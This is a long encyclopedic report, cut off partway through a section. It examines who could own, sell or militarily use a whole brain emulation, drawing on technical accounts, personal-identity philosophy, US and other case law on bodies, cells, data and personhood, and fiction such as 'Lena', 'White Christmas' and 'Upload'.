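# Ownership, Sale and Military Use of Uploaded Minds

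## What is an emulated mind, and what would it mean to own one?

Whole brain emulation, better known as mind uploading, is a hypothetical technology for copying a person's brain into software. A machine would scan the brain in fine detail, and a computer would then run a model that behaves as the brain did. Nobody has done this with a human brain, and experts dispute whether it is possible. Lawyers, economists, philosophers and novelists have written about the idea anyway, and they often return to the question of property. If a person became software, somebody else might own the computer that person ran on, and might sell the person's work or the person, or let an army use both.

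An emulated mind is any mind made in this way. An upload is an emulated mind made from one particular human, called the source person.

### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the standard technical account, came out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford of specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. It divides the work of emulating a brain into three steps.

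The first step is a scan, in which technicians fix the brain with chemicals, cut it into pieces small enough to image, and photograph every piece. The workshop's consensus was that the images would need a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are only some 50 nanometres across. Cutting destroys the brain, so most proposals assume that the person has already died or dies in the process. The brain might also be stored for a long time before scanning. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains after death, describes an influential plan by the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth in which a chemically fixed brain is sliced and imaged with an electron microscope. Critics object that such images would contain no molecular information.

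In the second step, software turns the images into a model. It traces each cell, finds the synapses (the junctions between cells), estimates how strongly each one acts, and records all this in a database. The result is a stored file, which this report calls "the scan". It stays inactive until someone runs it on a computer to start an emulated mind.

The third step is to run the model. A computer calculates, moment by moment, how each part of the model changes the others, and simulates a body and surroundings so that the brain has something to sense and move. Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a human-scale run would need about 20,000 GPUs, the processors that also run AI models, even if each model neuron were as simple as possible. That many GPUs would cost so much that few uploads would own the computer they ran on.

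Sandberg and Bostrom define an emulation as a model that reproduces the internal causes of a system's behavior, whereas a simulation reproduces only the outward results. A chatbot trained on a dead woman's letters may sound like her, but it contains no model of her brain. Sandberg and Bostrom also argue that engineers could build an emulation without understanding how the brain as a whole produces thought, as long as they knew its parts and the local rules by which those parts interact. A company might therefore possess a working mind that nobody there could explain.

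### Four things that could each have an owner

Suppose that Joan Pellow translates technical documents from Russian. She signs a contract with a storage company, which preserves her brain when she dies at sixty-one. Years later a laboratory scans it. A translation agency licenses the scan and runs it in rented space in a data centre.

Four things exist or have existed, and each could have a different owner. The storage company held the preserved brain and, until it was sliced, could have refused to release it or released it to another laboratory. The laboratory holds the scan, from which it can start Joan as often as it likes, always with her memories up to her death and none since. The agency has a running copy, one active mind started from the scan, who has spent eight months translating pump manuals and has formed opinions about the agency that are not in the scan. The data centre's owner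 has the hardware.

Owning one of these does not automatically give control over the others. Even with an indisputable claim to the scan, the laboratory needs a machine to run it. A technician at the data centre can switch Joan off even if the data centre has no claim to the scan.

### What the operator can do to Joan

The Oxford philosopher Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 account, said in an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that people could, among other things, start an emulation several times over, stop it, delete it, or restore it from a backup. This section considers each of these in turn, along with speed and editing, and assumes that the agency has full control of the machine.

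The agency copies Joan forty times to fill a large order. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) presents such copying as one of the technology's attractions, since many copies of one good mind could work on the same problem at once. The copies begin to diverge immediately because each has a different manual in front of her. They all remember signing the storage contract and think of Joan's daughter as their own.

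When the order is finished, the agency pauses thirty-nine of the copies. Pausing is painless because a paused copy experiences nothing. But if the next large order comes in six years, she will resume mid-sentence to find her daughter six years older. The agency needs no locks or guards to hold her, and she cannot object while she is paused.

The agency can also change her speed, if it has the hardware. Subjective time, the time an emulated mind experiences, depends on how fast the computer runs. At a hundred times normal speed, Joan lives through a year in under four days, which helps a client with a deadline. But it also isolates her from people living at normal speed. If her daughter takes ten minutes to reply to a message, Joan waits nearly seventeen hours. In a 2013 talk, reported in io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg asked whether an emulated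 person would have a right to run in real time so as to keep company with everyone else.

Editing an emulation is harder than copying one. Copying a file takes no knowledge of what is in it, but making Joan more patient means knowing which of her billions of connections to alter, and the engineers may not know. Sloat's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who expected that operators could imitate the effects of drugs or neurosurgery in software. He thought most such experiments would leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might raise its productivity. A surgeon with one patient could not accept those odds, but an operator with a backup can try the change on a spare Joan, delete her if it goes badly, and try again.

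Backups could benefit Joan, but they would also let the agency undo her refusals. Sandberg told Live Science that emulations could undergo "partial deaths", in which a mind is destroyed and then restored without its memories since the last save, and that these seem less bad than ordinary death. Suppose Joan refuses to translate a document because she thinks it will get someone killed. The agency restores her to that morning and rephrases the request, and it does this again each time she refuses. She remembers none of the earlier attempts, while the agency has a record of everything that failed. It may eventually find wording that works, and the Joan who agrees will believe that it asked her only once.

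The last issue is deletion. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a summary of Sandberg's work from his publisher, lists what happens if someone "kills" one version and leaves others running as an unresolved question. The deleted Joan loses whatever she alone had thought and felt since the copying, but the agency loses very little because it still has the scan.

None of these operations needed Joan's agreement, or even her knowledge. Each was an instruction to the computer, so whoever controls the hardware effectively controls her. Even people in the worst kinds of bondage have been able to run, hide, work badly or refuse, and their masters could not undo the refusal. Joan can refuse too, which gives her some leverage because the agency wants skilled work from her, but only until the next restore. She cannot leave unless someone moves her file to another machine, whose owner will then have the same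 powers.

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg 2014) lists several ways in which an emulated mind is vulnerable. Anyone with access to the system can erase or change its software. It has no self-contained body, and its survival depends on hardware that it "might not have causal control over". It may also suffer violations that it cannot detect, such as illicit copying. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza describe whoever runs a simulated world as having "godlike powers" over the minds inside it, including the power to go back to a save point and change the past. Chomanski (2022) quotes both sources in *Sims and Vulnerability*, which asks what institutions might protect such minds.

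Sandberg's list follows from how computers work, so it needs no experiment to support it. But his "might" is an important qualification, because an upload who owned a well-secured machine and held the only keys would be in a far better position than Joan. It is uncertain how secure any computer can be, and Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) make their advice on developing the technology depend on the answer. The Observer Research Foundation (2026), an Indian think tank, recently warned of much the same risks, including involuntary cloning and forced simulation.

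### Owning, selling and conscripting

Control is the ability to give the machine instructions, while ownership is the legal right to use a thing, keep others from using it, and pass it on. A thief who steals Joan's scan controls it but does not own it. Her daughter might inherit the scan and own it outright without ever running it.

Commodification means treating something as a good to buy, sell, license or rent. The agency did this when it licensed Joan's scan to translate pump manuals, with no military involvement. Militarisation means use by armed forces or intelligence services, whether the upload serves as personnel, as part of a weapon, or as a source of information. A government at war might conscript Joan to read intercepted Russian messages. It would buy nothing, and it might even recognise her as a citizen, since states conscript citizens.

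Sale and military use can coincide, as they would if a contractor sold a defense ministry a thousand copies of Joan, but they call for different remedies. A law against selling minds would not free the conscript, and a treaty against emulated soldiers would not help the copy translating manuals.

### Would Joan feel anything, and would she count?

The moral worry depends on an emulated mind being conscious, so that there is something it is like to be Joan waiting seventeen hours for a reply. It also depends on her having the moral status of a person, which does not follow from her being conscious. A mouse is presumably conscious, but few people think it has that status.

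Near the top of their scale of success, Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that can do a human job from one that has the same kind of subjective experience as the original brain, and from one that is a continuation of the original person. They say the first appears to need no strong metaphysical assumptions. An employer or an intelligence service needs only the first, so they would have an incentive to copy and run Joan even if she felt nothing, and they would have no commercial reason to find out whether she felt anything.

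The consciousness assumption is open to serious doubt. Chomanski reports an argument by the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum that consciousness might depend on the brain's particular hardware, for instance on how information passes between electrical and chemical form. A computer that reproduced only Joan's wiring might then reproduce her behaviour without her experience. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* treats this possibility as a reason not to upload anyone. Some authors set the matter aside. *Replication Ethics* (2017) assumes that emulations work, are conscious and keep their personal identity even when several run at once, but grants that other hypotheses are plausible.

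The case for Joan's moral status is that she remembers, plans, argues and objects as she did before, and it is hard to see why a change in the underlying material should cancel that. One possible objection is that biological brains have a special property that programs lack. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) considers one candidate, a kind of unpredictability that brains may or may not get from quantum physics. An imagined critic in the paper asks whether lacking this unpredictability would really make it acceptable to "murder" an emulated mind by deleting its file, and most people would want a better reason.

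In the Live Science interview, Sandberg advises us to assume that emulated people feel and deserve rights, even if we doubt it. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, quotes his concern that a duty never to switch emulations off could leave many damaged ones as "patients", using up resources with no realistic chance of a cure. Still, wrongly assuming that Joan feels would waste only electricity and some profit, a far smaller mistake than keeping forty captives because the agency wrongly assumed she feels nothing.

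### Is the upload still Joan?

Philosophers disagree about whether the upload is the woman who died. Optimists hold that a person is a pattern of memory and character, so Joan survives wherever the pattern continues. Pessimists hold that the scan makes a new person who merely resembles her. In *Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers gives an argument for each side. The pessimistic argument is that if the scan left Joan's brain unharmed, she would get up from the table, the upload would start running, and it would seem obvious that the upload was someone else. Destroying her brain during the scan could hardly turn that other person into Joan. The optimistic argument is that surgeons could replace her brain with electronics a sliver at a time over several years. She would not seem to stop existing at any point, and the result would be a computer running her mind. Some philosophers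 accept both intuitions and conclude that gradual replacement preserves the person while scanning and copying does not. Others reply that the same difficulties arise however slowly the brain is replaced.

As Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, explains, two copies cannot both be the same individual as the original, because they would then have to be the same individual as each other, and one can die while the other lives on. The blog compares this to an embryo that splits into twins. Defenders of branching identity, such as Michael Cerullo, whom Sloat quotes, say that one person can continue as several, each with an equal claim to the past. On some versions of this view, each branch is immediately a distinct person, and deleting it is a death. Hayworth locates personal identity mainly in memories, which could make it permissible in some contexts to create and delete branches as long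 as the memories survive.

Opinion is divided on whether a person would survive being copied. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 40.1% said that a teletransporter, which destroys a body and builds an exact replica elsewhere, would kill the person, while 35.2% said the person would survive. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, 73% of the 22 respondents at least leaned towards seeing an ideal emulation of themselves as genuine revival, and 23% leaned the other way. This small group was recruited through a biostasis conference, and many of its members have careers in the field, so the 73% figure is weak evidence of what other people would think.

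Several practical questions depend on whether the upload is Joan. If it is, the contract she signed in life might bind her, she might reasonably want her house back, and her daughter has in some sense not lost her. If the upload is a new person, Joan signed away somebody else's freedom, the house belongs to her heirs, and her daughter is bereaved and must deal with a stranger who remembers her childhood. A person deciding whether to be scanned also has more to fear on the first view, because she herself would wake up on the agency's machine. How wrong it is to own the upload depends much less on the answer, because a new person with Joan's memories would be just as vulnerable to the operator and would never have signed anything.

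## Who would own an uploaded mind under today's law?

No legislature has passed a law about uploaded minds, and no court has ruled on one. A judge deciding Joan's case today would borrow from rules about corpses, cell samples, databases and captive orcas. The judge would probably find that nobody fully owns her preserved brain, the laboratory owns the scan, the data centre owns the computers, and the running copy has no right to object. Most of the relevant cases are American, many of them Californian, and courts elsewhere could decide differently.

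### The preserved brain

English and American courts have long held that nobody can own a corpse. Relatives have little more than a right to take possession of it for burial. A storage company would therefore rely on the anatomical gift laws, under which American adults can leave their bodies to an organisation for research. Cryonics companies, which freeze the dead in the hope that future doctors can revive them, already take in customers this way. Orville Richardson was a member of one of them, Alcor, but his siblings buried him. In 2010 an Iowa appeals court ordered them to let Alcor dig him up. Joan's signature would probably prevail over her daughter's objections in the same way.

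The company might also gain rights through its work on the brain. In *Doodeward v Spence* (1908), a dispute over a preserved two-headed baby exhibited for money, the High Court of Australia held that someone who lawfully works on a body can acquire a right to keep it. Filling a brain with fixative so that it lasts for decades plausibly counts as such work.

A right to keep a brain does not by itself include a right to profit from it. The leading American case on profits is the Supreme Court of California's *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990). John Moore had leukaemia, and surgeons at the University of California, Los Angeles, removed his spleen in 1976. He alleged that his physician, David Golde, had arranged before the operation to use pieces of the spleen for research, and that Golde then had him travel from Seattle over seven years to give blood, skin, bone marrow and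 sperm. Golde grew a self-sustaining cell line from Moore's white blood cells, and the university patented it. A biotechnology company promised Golde and the university at least $330,000 over three years, and Golde acquired rights to 75,000 of its shares.

The court let Moore sue Golde for hiding these interests, because a patient who does not know of them cannot give informed consent. It refused to let him sue for conversion, the civil wrong of interfering with someone else's property. No earlier case had recognised such a claim over cells used in research, and California law already required removed tissue to be destroyed eventually. The court also held that the patented cell line was "factually and legally distinct" from the cells in Moore's body. It worried too about researchers who had received samples innocently, since conversion makes every later user liable.

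A laboratory would rely on the passage about the cell line, arguing that Joan supplied a brain and that the scan is a new thing produced by the laboratory's skill. But some of the court's reasoning would help the other side. Moore had claimed that his genetic material was the essence of his uniqueness, and the judges answered that the part the researchers used was the same in everyone, "no more unique to Moore than the number of vertebrae in the spine". The agency values Joan's scan for abilities that are not the same in everyone, namely her Russian and her feel for a badly written manual. The court's concern for innocent later users also fits her case poorly, since a later user of the scan puts her to work. The judges expressly left open whether removed cells could be property for some other purpose.

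The part of the ruling that Moore won might not help Joan at all, because it rested on a physician's special duty to a patient. The court found that the university, its researcher and the companies had no such duty of their own, and a storage company is not its customers' doctor either.

The family of Henrietta Lacks has had more success with claims of unjust enrichment, which argue that a company has kept a benefit it should in fairness hand over. Doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital took cells from her cervical tumour in 1951 without her knowledge, and these became the first human cells to reproduce indefinitely in the laboratory. Her estate has sued several drug companies on this basis, which avoids much of the argument about who owns the cells. The Reuters columnist Greene reports in *Novartis règle discrètement le litige concernant Henrietta Lacks* that a federal judge in Maryland refused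 in 2025 to dismiss the claims as too late.

According to WTOP News' *Novartis settles with Henrietta Lacks’ estate over use of her ‘stolen’ cells* (2026), Thermo Fisher settled in 2023 and Novartis in February 2026, both on confidential terms. The estate had demanded all the net profit Novartis made from the cell line. Cases against Ultragenyx and Viatris were still active then. Settlements bind only their parties, so neither sets a precedent, but both show that heirs can get something from a company seventy years after a doctor took the cells. If Joan's daughter won such a claim, she would receive money, but the copies would get nothing and the agency could keep running them.

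### The scan and the hardware

The hardware belongs to the data centre's owner, and a typical hosting contract lets the owner delete a customer's files when the customer stops paying.

A lawyer trying to establish who owns the scan would probably try copyright first. Copyright protects original works that somebody authored, and nobody authored Joan's brain, although she remembers some of the letters and translations she wrote. The laboratory has no better claim, because it aims to make an exact copy. In *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008), a company had measured Toyota's vehicles by hand and built precise digital models of them. A federal appeals court denied the models copyright, despite the labour involved, because they added nothing original to the cars. A brain scan would have an even weaker claim, since any originality in it would be a defect. The program that runs the scan does qualify for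 copyright, which belongs to the programmers who wrote it or their employer, as with any other software.

European law has a separate database right, which lasts fifteen years and protects a substantial investment in gathering data, even if the database is not original. The processed scan is a database of cells and connections, so the right might apply. But legislators had in mind collections whose entries users look up one by one, and a synapse means very little by itself. If the right did apply, it would belong to the laboratory that paid for the scanning, and the person scanned would get no share.

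Trade secrecy fits better. It protects information that is valuable because others lack it, whether or not anyone created it, provided that the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A laboratory that encrypts Joan's scan and licenses it under strict terms would meet this test fairly easily. The protection ends if the file becomes public, so the laboratory has a reason to guard it closely. Oddly, if a technician moved the running Joan to a friendlier owner's machine at her request, the laboratory could sue the technician for taking Joan as a trade secret.

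Data protection law gives rights to the person whom the data describes. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can see, correct and erase information about themselves, but the regulation covers only living people and leaves the dead to each member state. Joan's scan would fall outside it at her death unless a court accepted the running copy as a living person. Her daughter is alive, and the scan holds a great deal about her, so she might have a better claim over the memories of her own childhood than the copy who remembers it. It is unclear how a regulator would apply such a claim, because nobody knows how to find one memory in a scan.

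In *Artificial Intelligence Subordination*, the law professor Loza de Siles argues that American law has gradually extended personhood beyond the body and should now extend it to the data that surrounds each of us. She writes about living people whose data feeds automated systems, and compares the use of that data to involuntary servitude. If her argument applied to a brain scan, the file would be part of the customer, and a laboratory could not own it. Accepting this would be a large step for any court, and her article argues for changing the law more than it describes a change already made.

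### Laws about brain data

The closest existing laws cover devices that record brain activity, such as headsets sold for meditation or games. Chile was the first country to enforce such a law, having amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, bought a headset from the American company Emotiv, which stored recordings of his brain activity on its servers. He sued, and in August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the authorities to examine the device. The ruling established that a company's terms of service do not alone determine what it may do with a user's brain recordings. The amendment is worded broadly, and a Chilean court might well apply it to the scan used to create an uploaded mind.

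In 2024, Colorado and then California became the first US states to add neural data to the sensitive information protected by their general privacy laws. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* lists Montana and Connecticut as the next two, and notes that no comparable federal framework exists. Colorado protects neural data only where someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person, while Connecticut excludes recordings from nerves beyond the brain and spinal cord. All four laws are built around measurements of the *activity* of a nervous system.

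A laboratory that slices and photographs a chemically fixed brain records its structure but no activity, because a fixed brain has none. Read literally, California's law would therefore protect a few minutes of Joan's brainwaves recorded by a meditation headset, but not the scan of her entire brain. It would also cover any recordings of her living brain that technicians made to help calibrate the model. The running copy has activity again, but in a computer, and the privacy statute protects "consumers", meaning human residents of the state.

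In September 2025, three Democratic senators announced the MIND Act, a proposed federal law. It would instruct the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to study neural data and recommend rules, but it would not itself give anyone a right against a scanning company.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025, is closer in spirit to Joan's troubles. Stanford Law School describes it as grounded in dignity, freedom of thought and mental privacy. The text calls on states to prevent coercive control and manipulation, and it warns that workers may not be free to refuse. However, it is not binding, and it covers technology applied to people with bodies.

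Deletion, a common remedy in this field, would also destroy an upload. Girardi could ask Emotiv to delete his data without putting his mind at risk. But if a regulator found that the agency had obtained Joan's scan unlawfully and ordered it to erase everything, the order meant to protect her privacy would end her existence.

### The running copy

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. Humans qualify by being born and companies by registering, which is why a company can own a server, sign a contract and sue. The uploaded Joan was neither born nor registered. The biological Joan lost her legal personality when she died. American states define death as the irreversible end of breathing and circulation or of all brain function, with no exception for a mind that continues on a computer. Under current law, the upload is therefore not Joan. Joan is dead, her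 house has gone to her daughter, and the upload is a process on a rented machine.

Someone with title to Joan's file and a contract for the hardware would not need a document granting ownership of Joan herself, because under today's law there would be nothing else to own. She could not keep wages, rent her own server, or sue.

The strongest rule she could appeal to is the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which since 1865 has banned slavery and involuntary servitude except as punishment for crime. Most of the Constitution restrains only governments, but this ban binds private employers too. A commentary published by Marquette University Law School notes that the amendment, unlike the federal statutes that enforce it, does not contain the word "person", and suggests that this is why animal rights lawyers chose it as the basis for a suit on behalf of five captive orcas.

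The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California rejected that suit in *Tilikum et al v. Sea World Parks & Entertainment, Inc. et al* (2012). The activist group PETA and five individuals had sued in the orcas' name, alleging that SeaWorld kept them captive, separated them from their families and bred them against their will. Judge Jeffrey Miller ruled that the Thirteenth Amendment protects only humans. He cited an 1864 dictionary that defined slavery as the subjection of "one person to the will of another", and an 1870s opinion in which the Supreme Court said that "involuntary" could apply only to human beings. He added that the amendment's exception for criminal punishment made sense only for persons, since only they can be convicted of crimes. The lawyers had argued that courts have adapted other parts of the Constitution to new conditions. Miller replied that phrases like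 "due process" are open to such adaptation, while the ban on slavery addresses a single, fixed issue.

The ruling treats "human beings" and "persons" as the same thing. The difference didn't matter in a case about orcas, but it matters for an upload, which could be a person without being a human being. Joan's lawyers would argue that she fits the dictionary definition, as one person subject to the will of another, and that she understands a contract, a refusal and a prison sentence. The agency's lawyers would argue that the judge wrote "humans" and declined to stretch the amendment in the way a new technology would require. The agency has the easier case on the wording, but Joan has the easier case on the amendment's purpose. Other courts would not have to follow the ruling, because it came from a single trial judge.

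Joan would have trouble even getting a hearing. Miller decided that the amendment did not cover the orcas, so they had no standing to sue and his court had no jurisdiction. He therefore never ruled on how SeaWorld treated them. A judge could dismiss Joan's case by the same reasoning without hearing from her.

Some states have begun to deny legal personhood to artificial minds in general. Idaho passed a one-sentence law in 2022 that denies it to artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. Utah followed in 2024 with a longer list that includes bodies of water, plants and the weather. Legislators had chatbots and rivers with legal rights in mind, so it is unclear how these laws apply to uploads. Idaho does not define artificial intelligence, so Joan's lawyers could argue that hers is a natural intelligence running on an artificial machine.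 The state could answer that she is at least an inanimate object, and the court would have to decide whether she is. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would cover almost any working emulation, because it defines AI as software or systems capable of simulating humanlike thinking. If the Thirteenth Amendment did protect uploads, though, it would override all such state laws.

### How the law might classify uploads

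In JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction*, a 2021 commentary on the television comedy *Upload*, law scholars João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin explain how uploads could end up without personhood. In the series, a company hosts the dead in a digital resort, living relatives pay the bills, and the law does not recognise the residents as persons. Marinotti and Lubin argue that uploads could be enslaved without any new law, because copyright reserves authorship for humans, contract law enforces terms that customers accepted before they died, and a being without personhood cannot challenge either. The series' activists make matters worse by campaigning for everyone's right to be uploaded while ignoring the rights of people who already have been.

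The US Copyright Office registers only works that a human created, while a Chinese court in 2020 recognised copyright in articles written by an AI called Dreamwriter and gave the rights to its developer, Tencent. In the series, the host company owns whatever the residents make. Under the American rule, however, a work without a human author has no copyright, so anyone could reprint Joan's translations without paying. The agency would then want to argue that she is human in order to protect the translations, and that she is software in order to stop her from leaving. A court might not let it argue both.

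Muzyka (2013), in *The Right to be Uploaded*, sets out the choices a legislature would have. It could treat uploads as property, but he expects that owners would then mutilate the minds, cutting out aggression and despair to make better servants. It could protect uploads from certain harms without making them persons, much as it protects livestock. He thinks this option is more likely than it sounds, because many lawyers tie humanity to having a body and human parents. Or it could recognise uploads as human persons. To support full recognition, Muzyka observes that a patient with an artificial arm is no less a person, and asks why an artificial brain should be different. He also mentions treating uploads like human remains, which the law protects from desecration. A family could then keep a grandfather's upload in something like an urn and switch it on for birthdays, which Muzyka thinks could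 drive anyone insane.

Full recognition brings its own difficulties, and inheritance is the most immediate. If the upload is legally the same person as the source, nobody inherits anything. The upload keeps the house, the company and the debts, and Joan's daughter waits indefinitely. If the source is still alive, two people have a claim to one life. Muzyka offers three arrangements for that case:

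- The upload stays paused until the source dies.
- The source acts as guardian for three to five years, approving most of what the upload does, after which the upload becomes an independent adult.
- The upload counts at once as an adult descendant with the same surname, a different first name and no claim to the source's property or positions.

He noticed that guardianship fails for a child scanned at five, whose upload would legally come of age when the child was ten. He also rejected a version in which the upload stays subordinate until the source dies, because it gives the upload a motive to kill the source. The descendant model is the best fit for copying, since a person can have any number of descendants. But forty copies of Joan would begin adult life with her memories of owning a house, and they could live only on the agency's servers.

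Courts would also need a way to count persons. Osborne (2021), in *Personhood for Synthetic Beings*, notes that the law roughly assumes one person per body, even for patients with multiple personalities, and that software doesn't fit this assumption because one machine can run several minds and one program can control several machines. He proposes a test for non-organic persons based on intelligence, social interaction, self-consciousness and a substantive personality, and uses personality to tell one person from another. He had artificial intelligence in mind, and the test would be hard to apply to forty copies of Joan. They would start with a single personality and then diverge, so a court would have to decide when they became forty separate persons.

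### A customer dies and the company fails

Suppose Martin Szabo, who is dying of cancer in Sacramento, pays a company $200,000 for scanning and ten years of hosting. In his hospital bed, he uses a tablet to accept the company's standard terms, which give it ownership of "all data derived from the procedure". He dies during the scan, as everyone expected. The company starts running one copy of his mind, and fourteen months later it files for bankruptcy, owing a bank $60 million and the data centre four months' rent.

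Martin's widow can claim what is left of his brain, though only to bury or cremate it. As his heir, she can also ask for the unused hosting fees. Under American bankruptcy law, a few thousand dollars of a consumer's deposit is repaid ahead of ordinary creditors, and for the rest she ranks equally with ordinary creditors such as suppliers. She might also sue over his death. California allows terminally ill patients to take a lethal drug themselves, but it does not allow technicians to end a patient's life, and Martin's consent would not excuse them. Any damages she won would also rank with the ordinary creditors' claims, so she might receive very little even if her case was good.

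The scan is probably the company's most valuable asset. The trustee, whose job is to raise money for the creditors, will look for a buyer. If the bank's loan was secured on the company's intangible property, the bank will be paid first from the proceeds. The closest precedent is the genetic testing company 23andMe, which went bankrupt in 2025 holding the DNA data of millions of customers and sold its business for $305 million. California objected that the sale sidestepped its privacy laws. Atkins (2026) reports in *23andMe Beats Calif.'s Bankruptcy Sale Privacy Challenge* that on 29 September a federal judge in Missouri refused to undo the sale, partly because the state had no standing to challenge it. When a sale would break a company's privacy promises, bankruptcy law provides for an independent ombudsman to advise the court. Martin's terms gave the data away, so selling the scan may not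 break any such promise.

His widow's best hope is to attack the contract itself. Marinotti and Lubin thought that terms like these would survive in California, where a customer must show both that she signed under pressure and that the terms are overly harsh or one-sided. A court that does not regard uploads as persons will not see their mistreatment as harsh. This seems too pessimistic, because California judges a contract's fairness as of the time it was made, when Martin was a living man with full legal rights, giving up control of a complete copy of his mind. (Whether anyone can validly consent to that is also a moral question, and a harder one.) Even if his widow won, the judge would not free the copy. The scan would most likely pass to Martin's estate, and so to her.

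The copy has no claim in the bankruptcy. The trustee may sell the scan to a buyer who wants to put it to work, or stop paying for hosting that brings in no revenue, without consulting the copy. Legal personhood would give the copy only limited protection. The trustee could not sell him, and he could file a claim for the years of hosting he had paid for. But bankruptcy law lets a trustee reject a contract that costs too much to perform, leaving the customer with a claim for damages. The trustee could therefore still stop paying the data centre's rent, and the copy's claim would rank behind the bank's.

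## Could a person consent to having copies of themselves sold?

Before he died, Martin Szabo accepted his company's terms, and Joan signed a storage contract. Anyone who profits from their copies will cite these agreements as consent. Three works of fiction depict what might follow from such an agreement. One is about a file that any business can run, another about a household servant, and the third about an afterlife paid for by subscription.

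### "Lena"

"Lena", a 2021 short story by the British science fiction writer qntm, is written as an encyclopedia article about MMAcevedo, the first brain scan that anyone managed to run. Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate, volunteers for the scan in 2031. For years he or his organisation approves each copy that goes to a research group. In 2049 he learns that people are sharing the file without permission. He goes to court, and American judges rule that he has no right to control how anyone uses it. The file then spreads widely, and companies use it to steer vehicles and run kitchen machinery. Acevedo comes to call the upload the greatest mistake of his life and wants every copy deleted.

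The copies obey because their operators lie to them. Acevedo was scanned before anybody knew what happened to uploads, so each copy wakes up cheerful and curious about which experiment he has joined. Operators have found through trial and error that he cooperates best if they tell him it is the spring of 2033. An earlier date makes him wonder why the simulation is so good, and a much later one makes him ask about the world outside. Even so, the quality of his menial work drops after 200 to 300 subjective hours, and he revolts about a hundred hours later. The operator can then start a fresh, cheerful copy. Most other scans wake in terror, and operators subdue them with procedures called "red-washing" and "blue-washing", which qntm does not describe.

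Acevedo's consent was about as careful as consent can be, because he understood the science and approved copies one at a time. But his approval stopped mattering once other people had the file and the courts would not help him get it back.

### "White Christmas"

In "White Christmas", Charlie Brooker's 2014 special for the television series *Black Mirror*, a wealthy woman called Greta buys a copy of herself to run her home, because the copy knows how she likes her toast and how warm she likes her house. The company stores the copy in an egg-shaped device called a cookie. The copy wakes up believing that she is Greta and refuses to be a housekeeper.

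Matt, whose job is to train cookies, changes how fast Greta's copy runs. She spends three weeks alone in a blank white room with nothing to do, and when she still refuses to work, he gives her six months. Each period lasts only seconds for him. She comes out desperate for work and starts making the toast. Greta agreed to the procedure and paid for it, but her copy agreed only in the sense that she remembers booking it.

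The episode also has a copy who never agreed to anything. Police make a copy of a murder suspect, Joe, and put the copy in a simulated cabin, where he spends what feels like five years before he confesses to Matt. The confession will convict the living Joe. An officer then sets the copy's clock to a thousand years per minute, or 1.44 million years per day, and leaves a Christmas song playing.

### *Upload*

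In Greg Daniels's comedy *Upload*, the uploads are customers of a digital resort for the dead. Dying people choose to be uploaded, according to the pop culture site Punkee. Nathan Brown makes that choice in hospital after his self-driving car crashes. His girlfriend urges him to do it and pays Horizen, the technology company that owns the resort.

Horizen charges for Nathan's continued existence, and can keep charging because he has nowhere else to live, but nobody sells him to a third party. Daniels got the idea from watching his children play Club Penguin, an online game that sold furniture for a cartoon penguin's igloo. In TechRadar's *Inside Upload, Amazon Prime's new sci-fi comedy*, he says he concluded that a company running an afterlife would "charge you for everything". The magazine Creative Screenwriting mentions pop-up ads and subscriptions among the show's jokes. In The A.V. Club's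 *Greg Daniels on how Upload ties into The Office*, Daniels describes a heaven that lacks the justice people expect because only those with enough money get in.

Marinotti and Lubin (2021) point out that the law bars the residents from working or earning money directly, so they cannot support themselves. Nathan depends on his girlfriend, who decides what he buys, wears and eats, and he complains that he is "just this plaything". Of the source people in these stories, he perhaps had the most to gain from agreeing, but he agreed while injured and under pressure, and he cannot renegotiate now that he is uploaded.

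### What the stories are evidence of

A story can show how something would work, and readers can check the reasoning. Whoever writes the script, an operator who controls the clock can put a copy through months of solitary confinement in a few seconds of his own time. But Brooker's script can't establish whether six months alone would leave a person obedient or too damaged to run a house, because that is a question about psychology.

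Stories also provoke moral reactions, which are a kind of evidence in ethics. Many people are moved when Greta's copy begs for something to do, but not by the phrase "unauthorised copying". But people can react differently to the same story. In *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022), a MetaFilter discussion of "Lena", the novelist Charles Stross, who meant the future in his book *Accelerando* as a horrible warning, writes that he gets fan mail from people who think it is a utopia.

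None of this makes the events likely. Qntm insists in an essay that "Lena" is about how businesses already treat workers whose humanity they can keep out of sight, not about uploading. One MetaFilter commenter agreed: "The uploading is far-fetched. The inhumanity is not." Another defended science fiction that speculates literally about future problems. In Den of Geek's *Black Mirror interview*, Brooker calls his series an excuse to explore "what if" ideas and doubts that the Christmas episode has much of a lesson. Writers also need conflict, and a story about a copy who negotiates decent terms and enjoys the work would be dull. The number of grim stories about uploading is therefore very weak evidence of how uploading would go.

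### Mill and Nozick on selling oneself

People usually defend selling a copy by saying that the source person agreed to it. Philosophers have long argued about whether people can sell themselves, and the two best-known answers contradict each other.

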